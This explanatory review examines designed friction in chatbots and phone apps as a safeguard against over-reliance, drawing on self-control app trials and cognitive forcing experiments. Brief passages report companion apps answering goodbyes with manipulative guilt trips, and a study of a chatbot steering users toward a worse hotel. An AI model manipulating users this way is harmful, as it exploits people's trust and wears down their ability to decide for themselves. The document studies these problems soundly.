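# Deliberate friction in chatbots as a safeguard against over-reliance

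## What is designed friction, and why propose it for chatbots?

Designed friction is delay, effort or interruption that designers add to an interface to change how people use it. Examples include a banking app that asks customers to confirm a transfer and a website blocker that makes users wait before a news site opens. Much of the research on it concerns phones, email and social media. Some researchers and lawmakers now want friction in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude because they worry that people rely on chatbots too heavily. They worry about students and office workers who take answers without checking them, and also about people who use a chatbot to calm down or to get a task started.

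The proposal goes against the usual aim of interface design, which is to remove effort. The international standard for usability, whose 1998 wording Userfocus reproduces, defines usability in terms of the "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" with which people reach their goals. The later edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), lists time and human effort under efficiency. By that standard, an extra click makes a product worse unless it brings some other benefit. In *Reimagining the Role of Friction in Experience Design*, Ericson (2022) objects that designers have come to treat "friction-free" as the goal itself. Ericson prefers to define friction neutrally, as any physical or mental effort, and to decide case by case whether to remove it or add it. Ericson's example is someone who is saving for a house and knows they fritter money away. A payment app that shows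 a reminder of the house and asks for confirmation might help this person in a way that one-swipe payment does not.

### The case for small obstacles

In *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016) offered a psychological theory to support this dissent. They argued that designers should sometimes build in a microboundary, a small obstacle placed before an action to interrupt automatic behaviour and prompt reflection. They compared it to keeping a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still get at the card, but may reconsider the purchase while the ice melts.

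The theory behind designed friction is the dual-process account of thinking, which distinguishes a fast, habitual mode (System 1) from a slow, deliberate one (System 2). People rely on System 1 for most of the day. In *Self-Control in Cyberspace*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2019) apply this account to the use of digital devices. For example, a student opens a laptop to write an essay, but opening it triggers a habit, and the student is on Facebook before making any decision. System 2 can override the habit, but only if the essay is in the student's working memory at that moment (the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once) and resisting seems worth the effort. A microboundary is meant to delay the habit long enough for the student to remember the essay.

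The evidence in the 2016 paper is mixed. In one experiment that Cox and colleagues describe, people copied numbers more accurately when the type was harder to read, with no measurable loss of speed. Other studies found that lockouts, which briefly stop a user from continuing, made people pay more attention and plan better, but when the lockouts were too long, people switched to something else. The other examples are weaker evidence. Food diaries help people lose weight, and Cox and colleagues credit the effort of photographing food, but the record itself might be what helps. Their email example comes from interviews with office workers who had installed a second mail app to avoid answering work messages outside working hours. The interviews show that some people want obstacles, but they don't measure the effects of those obstacles.

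The office workers chose their own obstacles, as does anyone who freezes a credit card. Cox and colleagues left open how much that choice matters, and whether people stop noticing a microboundary after meeting it often enough.

The argument depends on the user acting mindlessly and being likely to choose otherwise on reflection. For the Saturday-night email this is quite plausible. Lyngs and colleagues use "self-control" only for such cases, where an impulse conflicts with a goal the person holds over time. Where there is no such conflict, an obstacle only makes a considered action harder. The argument also depends on the user being able to engage System 2 when prompted. Lyngs and colleagues report that deliberate control weakens with fatigue and low mood, and that Facebook users are worse at limiting their time on the site when they feel bad. A pause may therefore help least when the user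 is tired or upset.

Five years later, several of the same researchers set out a research agenda in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction* (Gould, Chuang and colleagues, 2021). They described frictions as changes that make an interaction more taxing in some way, but acknowledged that the field had no clear definition and had not settled whether a friction must work to count as one. In one of their examples, Twitter asked people who were about to share a link they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. In another, a countdown before Facebook posts went live prevented accidental posts but irritated some users. Security warnings, a third example, had lost their effect because people clicked through them so often that the click became part of the routine.

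The agenda listed five open questions. Which situations suit friction? What best gets people to think more slowly? How quickly do they get used to an obstacle, and what can designers do about it? Would it be better to change people's habits than to steer them with friction? How much friction gives people room to think without spoiling the experience? All five apply to chatbots, but the last is harder to answer for them because the same chatbot may help one person with a tax form and another with a panic attack.

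### Whose friction, and where it falls

Chatbots already produce a lot of friction by accident. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an automated classifier on 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website and found that something slowed the user down in 49.7% of them. Sometimes the model invented a fact or couldn't do what the user asked, and sometimes the user gave too little detail. Most often, in 42% of the cases with friction, a vague request and a wrong guess made each other worse. Some of this friction was useful, because resolving it led to a clearer request or taught the user something. Any designed friction would add to this accidental friction.

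Friction can also serve the company at the user's expense. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps that simulate a friend or partner and found that 37% of 1,200 goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, such as "You're leaving already?" *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults about their romances with AI companions. It calls such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's wish to look after a relationship.

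Cox and colleagues would distinguish these replies from microboundaries by the kind of thinking involved. Dark patterns, which are designs that push people into things they may not want, rely on users acting automatically, whereas a microboundary prompts them to think. This test works poorly for guilt trips, which may well make someone stop and think. It seems more useful to ask whom the obstacle serves. Gould and colleagues point out that some businesses profit from automatic behaviour and so have little reason to interrupt it.

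Designs also differ in when the friction occurs. It can come before access, and *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot have autistic users outline a task before it generates anything. Turn-level friction occurs within a single exchange. One prototype in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) refuses any prompt of fewer than 20 words. Session-level friction applies to a whole period of use. For example, a chatbot might suggest a break after an hour of conversation. Exit friction makes it harder to end a conversation or leave a service, as the companion apps' replies to goodbyes do.

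These kinds of friction add up differently. A user meets an obstacle before access once, and it might prevent a conversation they never really meant to have. Friction at the turn level recurs with every message, so someone who talks a problem through over thirty messages meets it thirty times. A break reminder takes almost no effort to dismiss, so it burdens users little but is also easy to ignore.

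The aims also differ. Friction on a phone is often meant to reduce phone use. Chen and Gero wanted people to keep using the chatbot but do more of the thinking themselves. They dropped designs with long delays before a reply because they thought the wait might feel like a punishment in a quick exchange. A design can achieve one of these aims and not the other, so it matters which one a proposal is for.

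### Three problems under one name

Most of these proposals are meant to prevent over-reliance, which is reliance that leaves the user worse off than less reliance would. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) apply it to particular acts, such as accepting a wrong output or delegating a decision one shouldn't, and use "overdependence" for a longer-term pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgment and learning. In the broad sense, over-reliance covers three very different problems with chatbot use.

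The most familiar form of over-reliance is accepting wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. Renée Richardson Gosline, whose work appears in MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?*, finds that people fixate on AI-generated content even when they know it may contain errors. Good prose makes this worse because, according to *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, learners tend to mistake an answer that is easy to read for one they have understood. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that address this problem by making people think before they see or accept a system's answer.

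A second problem is losing skills. Calculators made many people slower at mental arithmetic, but few mind, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models are different because they affect writing, reasoning and judgment all at once, and still make mistakes that people need those same skills to catch. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht add in *Against frictionless AI* (2026) that effort gives people a sense of competence and meaning as well as knowledge. They say these benefits rise with moderate difficulty but fall once the difficulty overwhelms the person.

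The third problem is that a chatbot may take the place of other people. Zohar and colleagues compare loneliness to hunger, an unpleasant signal that prompts people to seek what they need, and they fear that an AI companion will quiet the signal without meeting the need. They make an exception for people cut off from company by age, disability or circumstance, saying it would be cruel to deny them such a companion. They base their argument on earlier research on effort and loneliness, and didn't test what happens when a chatbot becomes harder to use.

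A single remedy is unlikely to fix all three. A pause before accepting an answer might catch an invented court case, but it won't give practice to someone whose writing is getting rusty or a friend to someone who needs one. The third problem is also the hardest to recognise from outside, because the definition depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Emotional reliance, which means regularly turning to a chatbot for comfort, reassurance or company, is not harmful by definition. It may have left the user worse off if they would otherwise have phoned a sister, but probably not if they would have lain awake alone.

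### Calming down and getting started

The picture of the mindless user is especially inaccurate for two uses of chatbots. One is emotional regulation, which the psychologist James Gross, quoted in *Emotion Regulation and Emotion Work*, defines as the ways in which people affect what they feel, when they feel it and how they show it. Ma and colleagues, who analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT and autism, quote a user who typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and reported that it helped.

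The other is executive support, meaning help with planning, starting, ordering and finishing tasks. The abilities that people use for these things go by the name of executive function, and difficulty with them is called executive dysfunction. In the account by the psychologist Adele Diamond that *Assessment Tools for Executive Function and Adaptive Function Following Brain Pathology* summarises, executive function has three core parts: inhibition, working memory and the ability to switch between tasks or ideas. Planning builds on all three. One of the users in Ma and colleagues' collection, stuck in what they called task paralysis, gave ChatGPT everything they had to do and asked it to help them set priorities. (The researchers could not confirm anyone's diagnosis, or rule out that a chatbot had written some of the posts, so these are illustrations and no guide to how common such uses are.)

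Both users wanted low-effort access, meaning help that takes few words and few steps and comes without a wait. Chen and Gero's 20-word minimum would have blocked the seven-word message from the pool. They tried that design on short writing tasks and did not propose it for people in distress, but a general-purpose chatbot receives writing requests and messages from people in distress through the same text box.

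System 2 needs working memory and inhibition, two of Diamond's three core executive functions, to hold a goal in mind and override a habit. Friction works by calling on these functions, so for someone with executive dysfunction, it may draw on the same abilities that they came to the chatbot to supplement.

These users can still become over-reliant, because deliberate use can turn into habit. One user in Ma and colleagues' study first found ChatGPT useful for emails and later couldn't send one without it. But the person at the pool had a reason for asking, and a moment's reflection might only have confirmed it. Others in the study turned to ChatGPT because they were afraid of wearing out the people they loved. A method designed for mindless use may not suit people who deliberately go to a chatbot for help they find hard to get elsewhere.

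## What has friction done for people who overuse their phones?

The best field evidence on designed friction comes from digital self-control tools, which are apps that people install to limit their own phone use. A well-studied example is one sec, which inserts a pause before other apps open. People who use it open those apps much less often, and the effect can last for months. It is less clear whether they feel better as a result, or how much of the reduction comes from the pause.

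### Six seconds before Instagram

Users of one sec choose which apps to put it on. If they choose Instagram, then when they tap its icon, one sec covers the screen with a message and an animation that guides them through a breath. This takes six seconds unless they have set a different length. They then see figures on their recent use and two buttons, which always let them either continue to Instagram or go back to the home screen.

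Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 new users of the app for six weeks. When one sec interrupted participants as they tried to open an app, they gave up the attempt 36% of the time on average. By the end of the study, they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, the two effects reduced actual openings by an estimated 57%. Participants also reported spending less time on the apps and feeling more satisfied with how they used them.

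The 57% figure probably overstates the effect a little. The researchers compared participants with their own first week, and people may well install a tool like this when their phone use is at its worst, so some would have cut down anyway. According to one sec's research page, only users who opt in and complete surveys at the start and the end contribute data, which probably leaves out people who gave up on the app. Grüning is the company's lead scientist, and Riedel developed the app. Both worked on the two other one sec studies described below, so the three studies are not independent tests.

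Grüning and colleagues ran a separate online experiment to find out which part of the app reduced use. In it, 500 people could watch social media clips. Viewing fell most when people had an explicit option to skip a clip. A delay also reduced viewing, but a message asking people to think it over had no effect. This slightly weakens the case that a pause works by prompting reflection. The option to skip seems to matter more, though it may also prompt people to decide whether to watch.

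*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* is the main source on longer use. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) analysed past logs from 1,039 existing one sec users, who had used the app for 13.4 weeks on average. All of them had chosen the friction themselves, mostly for social media. They could pick from six kinds of pause, including following a dot with a finger, looking at their own face through the phone's camera and turning the phone round three times. Nine in ten used the default breathing exercise at some point, and only two people tried turning the phone. The study did not compare how well the six worked.

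Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply for about three weeks and then levelled off. Haliburton and colleagues had no records of total screen time, and none from before people installed the one sec app. Because they recruited current users, they also couldn't count people who had already stopped using it.

### A test on paid teenagers

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports a more rigorous test, an experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. They had volunteered for a study that offered a gift card worth about €54 at the end, and were not necessarily looking for a way to cut down. For two weeks, the one sec app only recorded their social media use. The authority then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of friction for four weeks. The waiting group had to pause for six seconds each time they opened a social media app.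 The planning group had to enter how long they meant to stay, and do a small task, such as tracing a pattern, if they wanted more time. The reflection group had to answer two questions every fifth time they opened an app, one about why they wanted to use it and one about how they felt.

In one experiment, waiting cut participants' time on social media by 36% and planning cut it by 31%, or about an hour a day for someone who had been spending three. Reflection questions made little difference, perhaps because they came up so rarely. A preprint on the same experiment, *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, reports slightly larger reductions of 38.0% and 33.8%. The experiment had no group without friction, but the reflection group is a rough substitute. Its use changed little, so other events that autumn probably don't explain much of the reductions in the waiting and planning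 groups.

Only 8.2% of participants quit after the study began, at similar rates across the three groups. More were lost before it began, when 88 of the 400 recruits did not set up the app properly and another 43 were excluded for technical reasons.

The pattern of use changed as well as the total. Teenagers in the waiting group opened social media 59% less often but stayed 40% longer when they did. Those in the planning group made 38% fewer visits, each 27% longer on average. A pause before opening social media seems to prevent quick checks more than long visits.

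The teenagers' well-being, their satisfaction with social media and their sense of connection to others did not change. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority treats this as good news, because the teenagers gave up an hour of use a day and didn't seem to miss it. That's fair, but one might also have hoped that the extra hour would do them some good. The clearest hint of a benefit is that the gap between a teenager's last use in the evening and first use the next morning grew by about 15 minutes, though the logs can't show whether they slept during the extra time.

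A smaller trial, of an app called Wellspent, did have a control group. For three weeks, half of its 70 iPhone users saw full-screen reminders when they passed a time limit they had set themselves. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, this group spent less time on the apps that troubled them most and scored better on a measure of problematic smartphone use. They did not improve on problematic social media use, or in their belief that they could control their own behaviour. Here too, friction had a clearer effect on people's behaviour than on how they felt about it.

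### Interrupting someone who is already scrolling

one sec acts before an app opens. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, tested friction on people who had been scrolling through short videos for 15 minutes without a break. The participants were adults with Android phones in the US and the UK, and the researchers paid them to take part for a week. Each interruption took one of three forms, chosen at random. One was a pop-up that suggested a break and took a single tap to dismiss. The other two built up over three and a half minutes. Either black spots gradually covered the video, or the phone vibrated more and more strongly. The hope was that a gentle start would annoy people less and that the build-up would make the friction hard to ignore.

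People stopped scrolling soonest with the plain pop-up, after a median of 7 seconds, compared with 28 seconds with the vibration and 56 seconds with the spots. They also rated the pop-up highest on average, although those who took longer to stop rated it lower, and ratings of the spots fell less over time. People with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibration, while people with high self-control did about equally well with either. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that subtle friction may not work for the users who need it most.

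The study has important limits. Every long scrolling session was interrupted, so the results rank the three designs but don't show how much any of them reduced scrolling. The pop-up had an advantage because it appeared all at once and looked like reminders people already knew. Participants also had a financial reason to stop, since they earned about 50p for each questionnaire and got one only after they stopped scrolling. In 13.7% of cases they returned within five minutes and scrolled long enough to trigger another interruption. The app did not record returns too short to trigger one. Of the 792 people who registered, 524 never installed the app, 214 completed the week, and 104 encountered all three designs and entered the main analysis.

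Other researchers have put friction inside the social media site. In a 2020 study by Lyngs and colleagues, Facebook users had to state why they were visiting and then saw reminders of their reason. According to a summary by Haliburton and colleagues, people visited less often and spent less time there each day. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching off features that hold people's attention, such as infinite scrolling, reduced distraction by 21%. They also describe a design that made people interact with each post before scrolling to the next. Users paid more attention to individual posts but found the repetition frustrating. That design is the closest of these to turn-level friction in a chatbot.

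### Getting used to it, getting round it and giving it up

Friction can wear off as people get used to it. Users in the study by Haliburton and colleagues turned back after 33% of interruptions overall, but the share fell over time. The researchers see this as a good sign because they think people had stopped opening apps mindlessly, so the remaining attempts were intentional. One participant reported usually continuing because "I tend to have an objective". Another had got used to the wait as part of opening Instagram, and it no longer stopped them as much. Both intent and habituation could explain the falling share. Total attempts also fell, which suggests that habituation isn't the only cause, but the logs don't record why anyone opened an app.

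Other tools have lost their effect faster. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, which used the iPhone's own settings to discourage screen time, old habits began to return after a few days. Designers could keep changing the friction so that people don't get used to it. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, which found that rotating such interventions made them more effective but also led more people to drop out.

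Many people stop using friction for a while. In the one sec logs, 280 users (27%) had at least one gap of more than two days, which Haliburton and colleagues count as a break. Attempts to open apps rose sharply just before a break, were high again just after it, and fell within hours of the pauses returning. The researchers infer that the benefit does not outlast the friction. Some of these gaps may have been weekends away from the phone, but the surge beforehand suggests that people often switched one sec off because they wanted to scroll.

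People also find ways around friction. One person's screen time limits failed because they used social media in a browser instead, and they then turned to one sec. The Danish teenagers were supposed to connect all their content-focused social media apps to one sec, but the authority couldn't check that they had. *Attention Nooks* (Sathya and Nakagaki, 2026) reviews earlier work on self-control tools and describes both high dropout and new habits that form around the obstacle.

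Good figures on uninstalling are scarce, since studies of existing users miss the people who have left. There is a figure for people who keep a tool but stop using its friction. Detox, an iPhone app, blocks chosen apps each morning until the user completes a short check-in. It also has an optional nudge that blocks them briefly after too much continuous use. Peña--Albert, Ingram and colleagues, in *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (2026), found that 252 of 472 check-in users (53%) had turned the nudge off or set its limit too high to trigger. When the researchers invited 138 of them to set it up again, 63 agreed. The share of these 63 who triggered a nudge on a given day rose from about 30% to 59% the following week, but the gain had gone within about a month. (The 30% sits oddly with the claim that they had all disabled the nudge. Perhaps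 some had done so only days before.)

These people had sought out a self-control tool and were still opening it every day. Users would probably resist friction more if a company switched it on for everyone.

### Does this carry over to chatbots?

Friction worked on phones under favourable conditions. The phone use it interrupted was largely habitual, many people already wanted to cut back, and they seem to have lost little by stopping. Using a chatbot for comfort or for help with a task meets these conditions only some of the time.

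Habit is the condition that chatbot use is most likely to meet. Before the friction began, the Danish teenagers opened social media a median of 50 times a day, too often to have made a fresh decision each time. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance whenever a worry comes back may be acting just as automatically, and a pause might help them notice. The message from the swimming pool doesn't fit this pattern, though, and for someone who can't get started on a task, the habit may well be scrolling. Meinhardt and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often scrolled to put something off or to cope with negative feelings. A pause before TikTok could help this person start work, but if they had turned to the chatbot instead, a pause would get in their way.

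The same research implies that some participants in the phone studies were scrolling for comfort. An earlier study, which Meinhardt and colleagues also describe, found that people who were at home and in a low mood stopped sooner after an interruption. So a bad mood doesn't necessarily make friction ineffective, but these people may have felt no better after they stopped.

Some chatbot users have a goal that friction could serve, such as a student who wants to write their own first drafts. Others see nothing wrong with how they use chatbots. The phone studies suggest that people can respond to friction even if they didn't seek it out, since the paid Danish teenagers cut back too. But those teenagers had agreed to take part and could leave. None of these experiments shows what happens when friction is added to a product people already rely on, without giving them a say.

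The biggest difference is that people may lose more by turning back from a chatbot than from a phone app. The Danish results suggest that most of the skipped visits were worth little to the teenagers. But one person in the study by Haliburton and colleagues left Snapchat out of one sec because they needed to open it quickly to take pictures. Another found the pause on Instagram difficult because friends' messages arrived in the same app they were overusing. Chatbots mix uses in the same way, and someone who gives up on a message while overwhelmed is still overwhelmed and may have nobody else to ask.

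This also makes the phone studies' main measure hard to reuse. When someone who wants to quit Instagram turns back at the pause, that can reasonably count as a success. But a fall in chatbot openings would look the same whether people had broken a habit or given up on getting help. And if chatbot users reacted like the people in the Danish study, whose visits grew longer, a pause at the start would remove many quick questions and leave the long conversations, which may be the ones that worry people most.

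Friction also reduced phone use among teenagers with low self-control, which would be surprising if it worked by calling on their self-control. In the Danish experiment, planning cut use by 36% among teenagers with low self-control and by 25% among those with high self-control, while waiting worked for both groups. A low score on a self-control questionnaire is not the same as executive dysfunction, but the result suggests that friction can help people who struggle to regulate themselves.

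The evidence from phones is less reassuring about chatbots, however. Friction on a phone makes it easy for users to put the phone down, which they already wanted to do. Friction in a chatbot makes it just as easy for someone who needs help starting a tax return to give up, leaving the return undone. If friction is effective at stopping people with low self-control from using their phones, it may also stop them from getting help.

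## Does making people think first stop them accepting wrong AI advice?

In the phone studies, friction succeeds when someone decides not to continue. Researchers who study AI advice usually want people to keep using it but catch its mistakes. They have mostly tested cognitive forcing functions, which make people think first. These often reduce the acceptance of wrong advice, but they can also make people reject good advice, so decisions may be no better overall.

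### A test with photographs of meals

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid jumping to conclusions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Having an AI explain its answers had done little to reduce over-reliance, though many researchers had hoped it would help people spot the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely read each explanation critically and instead took it as a sign that the AI was competent.

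The analysis covered 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested answers and identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the other cases, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate.

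In the ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion immediately, along with figures on how much carbohydrate the swap would cut and how similar it would taste. One version also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three other designs added friction. In the first, participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, supposedly while the AI processed the image. The third hid the suggestion until they clicked a button.

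When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, participants followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% in the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% in the ordinary designs and 27% with forcing. But people who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so even with forcing, a wrong suggestion was much worse than none. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

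Across all the questions, participants found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right.

### Who liked it and who gained

One of two drawbacks Buçinca and colleagues reported was that people handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation across designs, and the average ratings differed less than it might suggest. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult, and the differences in liking and trust could be due to chance. Participants also used each design for only 13 questions, and people might resent the forcing designs more over weeks of use.

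The other drawback was that the benefit seemed to go mainly to people with a high need for cognition, a trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by asking, for example, whether people prefer complex problems to simple ones. Buçinca and colleagues used four such questions and split the participants at the median score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring half. In the low-scoring half it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues warned that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups.

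It's reasonable to worry that forcing designs mainly help people who score high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, but the evidence for this is thin. When participants only had to find the ingredient to remove, both halves improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Buçinca and colleagues tested each half separately, and a significant gain in one half but not the other doesn't establish that the gains differ. High scorers also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers rated them about the same.

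Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people with a low need for cognition over-rely more. But in the ordinary designs, when finding the ingredient, low scorers followed the wrong suggestion less often than high scorers (50% of the time, compared with 77%). Low scorers also made many more mistakes of their own, so this doesn't mean that they judged the suggestions better.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites another study that provides some support, in which people with a high need for cognition gained more from explanations that came without a recommendation. But the trait concerns what people enjoy, and someone who enjoys hard problems may still be unable to start a tax return. We therefore can't infer from these results how forcing affects people with executive dysfunction.

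### When is an answer worth checking?

Buçinca and colleagues explained over-reliance with dual-process theory, in which people fall back on mental shortcuts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat it as more of a choice. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the expected benefit, though not necessarily consciously, and accept the answer unless the benefit is greater.

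Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. People accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance, since following a line takes much less effort than solving the maze. Writing out the same route as directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce it. In one version, the line turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one.

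None of these studies used forcing, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it also works by changing how much effort each option takes. An example with invented numbers shows how it could succeed or fail. Suppose someone wants to know whether they can deduct a train fare from their tax. A right answer is worth 30 minutes of effort to them, and a wrong one is worth nothing. They believe the chatbot is right 80% of the time. Asking it takes one minute, checking its answer takes eight, and working the answer out without it takes 15. Checking or working alone always leads to the right answer.

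Accepting the chatbot's answer is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 1 = 23 minutes. Checking it is worth 30 − 1 − 8 = 21 minutes, so the user doesn't check. Now suppose the chatbot makes them write down their own answer first, which takes five minutes. That does part of the checking, and the rest takes only three minutes. For someone who is exhausted, writing down an answer first might take 12 minutes.

| Value in minutes (invented numbers) | Accept the answer | Check it | Work alone | Best choice |
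|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forced step | 23 | 21 | 15 | Accept |
| Forced step takes 5 minutes | 18 | 21 | 15 | Check |
| Forced step takes 12 minutes | 11 | 14 | 15 | Abandon the chatbot |

The same friction leads one person to check the answer and the other to stop using the chatbot. If the exhausted person couldn't find the answer alone, they would put up with the forced step, because 14 minutes is still better than nothing. So if people keep using a chatbot after a company adds friction, that doesn't show the friction is a small burden.

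A plain delay, by contrast, makes accepting the AI's advice and checking it less appealing by the same amount in this model, so it leads to more checking only if people use the time to think. Buçinca and colleagues hoped people would do that during the 30-second wait they imposed.

Even the person who starts checking ends up with 21 minutes of value instead of 23. In this model, friction can only make people worse off if they judge the odds and the stakes correctly, but it can help those who trust the chatbot too much. If the chatbot were really right only 60% of the time, accepting its answer would be worth 17 minutes, and the five-minute step would leave the person four minutes better off. Friction might also be justified when a mistake would harm someone else, such as a doctor's patient.

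The cost-benefit account fits a pattern in research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks suited to their work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The meal experiment used Mechanical Turk workers too, so people who care about the answer may over-rely on AI less than its results suggest.

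### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which people reject or ignore advice that would have helped them. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing in the meal experiment reduced reliance on correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. If an experiment measured only how often people accept wrong answers, a design that made everyone ignore the AI would score perfectly.

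*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. Its 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, or estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. Answering first already forces people to think, so the experiment tested what further friction adds. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice, another saw highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and a third saw the model's reasoning without its final answer. A control group got ordinary advice.

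On the jar task, people who weren't given the final answer ignored bad advice 43% of the time, compared with 15% in the control group. But the share who moved towards advice that would have improved their estimate fell from 91% to 67%. Some may have decided that the remaining arithmetic wasn't worth doing. None of the designs significantly improved people's final answers on either task.

Whether this trade is worth making depends on how often the advice is good. If people behaved the same way with advice that was good nine times out of ten, leaving out the final answer would stop them accepting about three bad pieces of advice and about 22 good ones in every 100. Accepting one bad answer about a medicine could still do more harm than missing many good ones. But the more accurate chatbots become, the more good advice this kind of friction will stop people accepting.

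The simple reminder was the only design that significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice on the logic questions. It had no such effect on the jars. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last once people got used to the reminder.

### Do the results hold up?

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested explanations that left out part of the reasoning, so people had to fill it in themselves. In two studies, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts, these partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

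Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Before judging the work, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to consider what would happen if a step changed. Over-reliance was significantly lower with the questions about assumptions than with those about changed steps, but neither kind did significantly better than no questions. Ghosh and colleagues still conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, those questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions.

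In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their decisions, for instance towards a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings. Without protection, they followed its recommendations 72% of the time. A warning that appeared when a second system detected manipulation cut this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63%, which was not significantly better than no protection. With only 150 people in five groups, the study is too small to rule out a slight benefit from the written reply, but it gives no reason to require one.

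*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which forcing failed to counteract biased AI advice. *Who Does What?* reports that forcing may worsen automation bias in some settings, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. Alert fatigue resembles the habituation in some of the phone studies, but a doctor who stops noticing alerts may miss an important one.

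Hesitation alone may not stop people from accepting wrong advice. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what 77 people did while working with a chatbot whose replies contained planted errors. Some of those who relied heavily on it had doubts and asked follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information. A pause might give such people time to doubt an answer but no way to check it.

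### When there is no answer key

Every study that measured over-reliance needed a way to tell good advice from bad. Buçinca and colleagues knew which ingredient had the most carbohydrate, and Bo and colleagues had counted the 403 chickpeas in one of their jars. Bo and colleagues think their measures would also work for other tasks where some outcomes are clearly better than others, such as writing code that runs.

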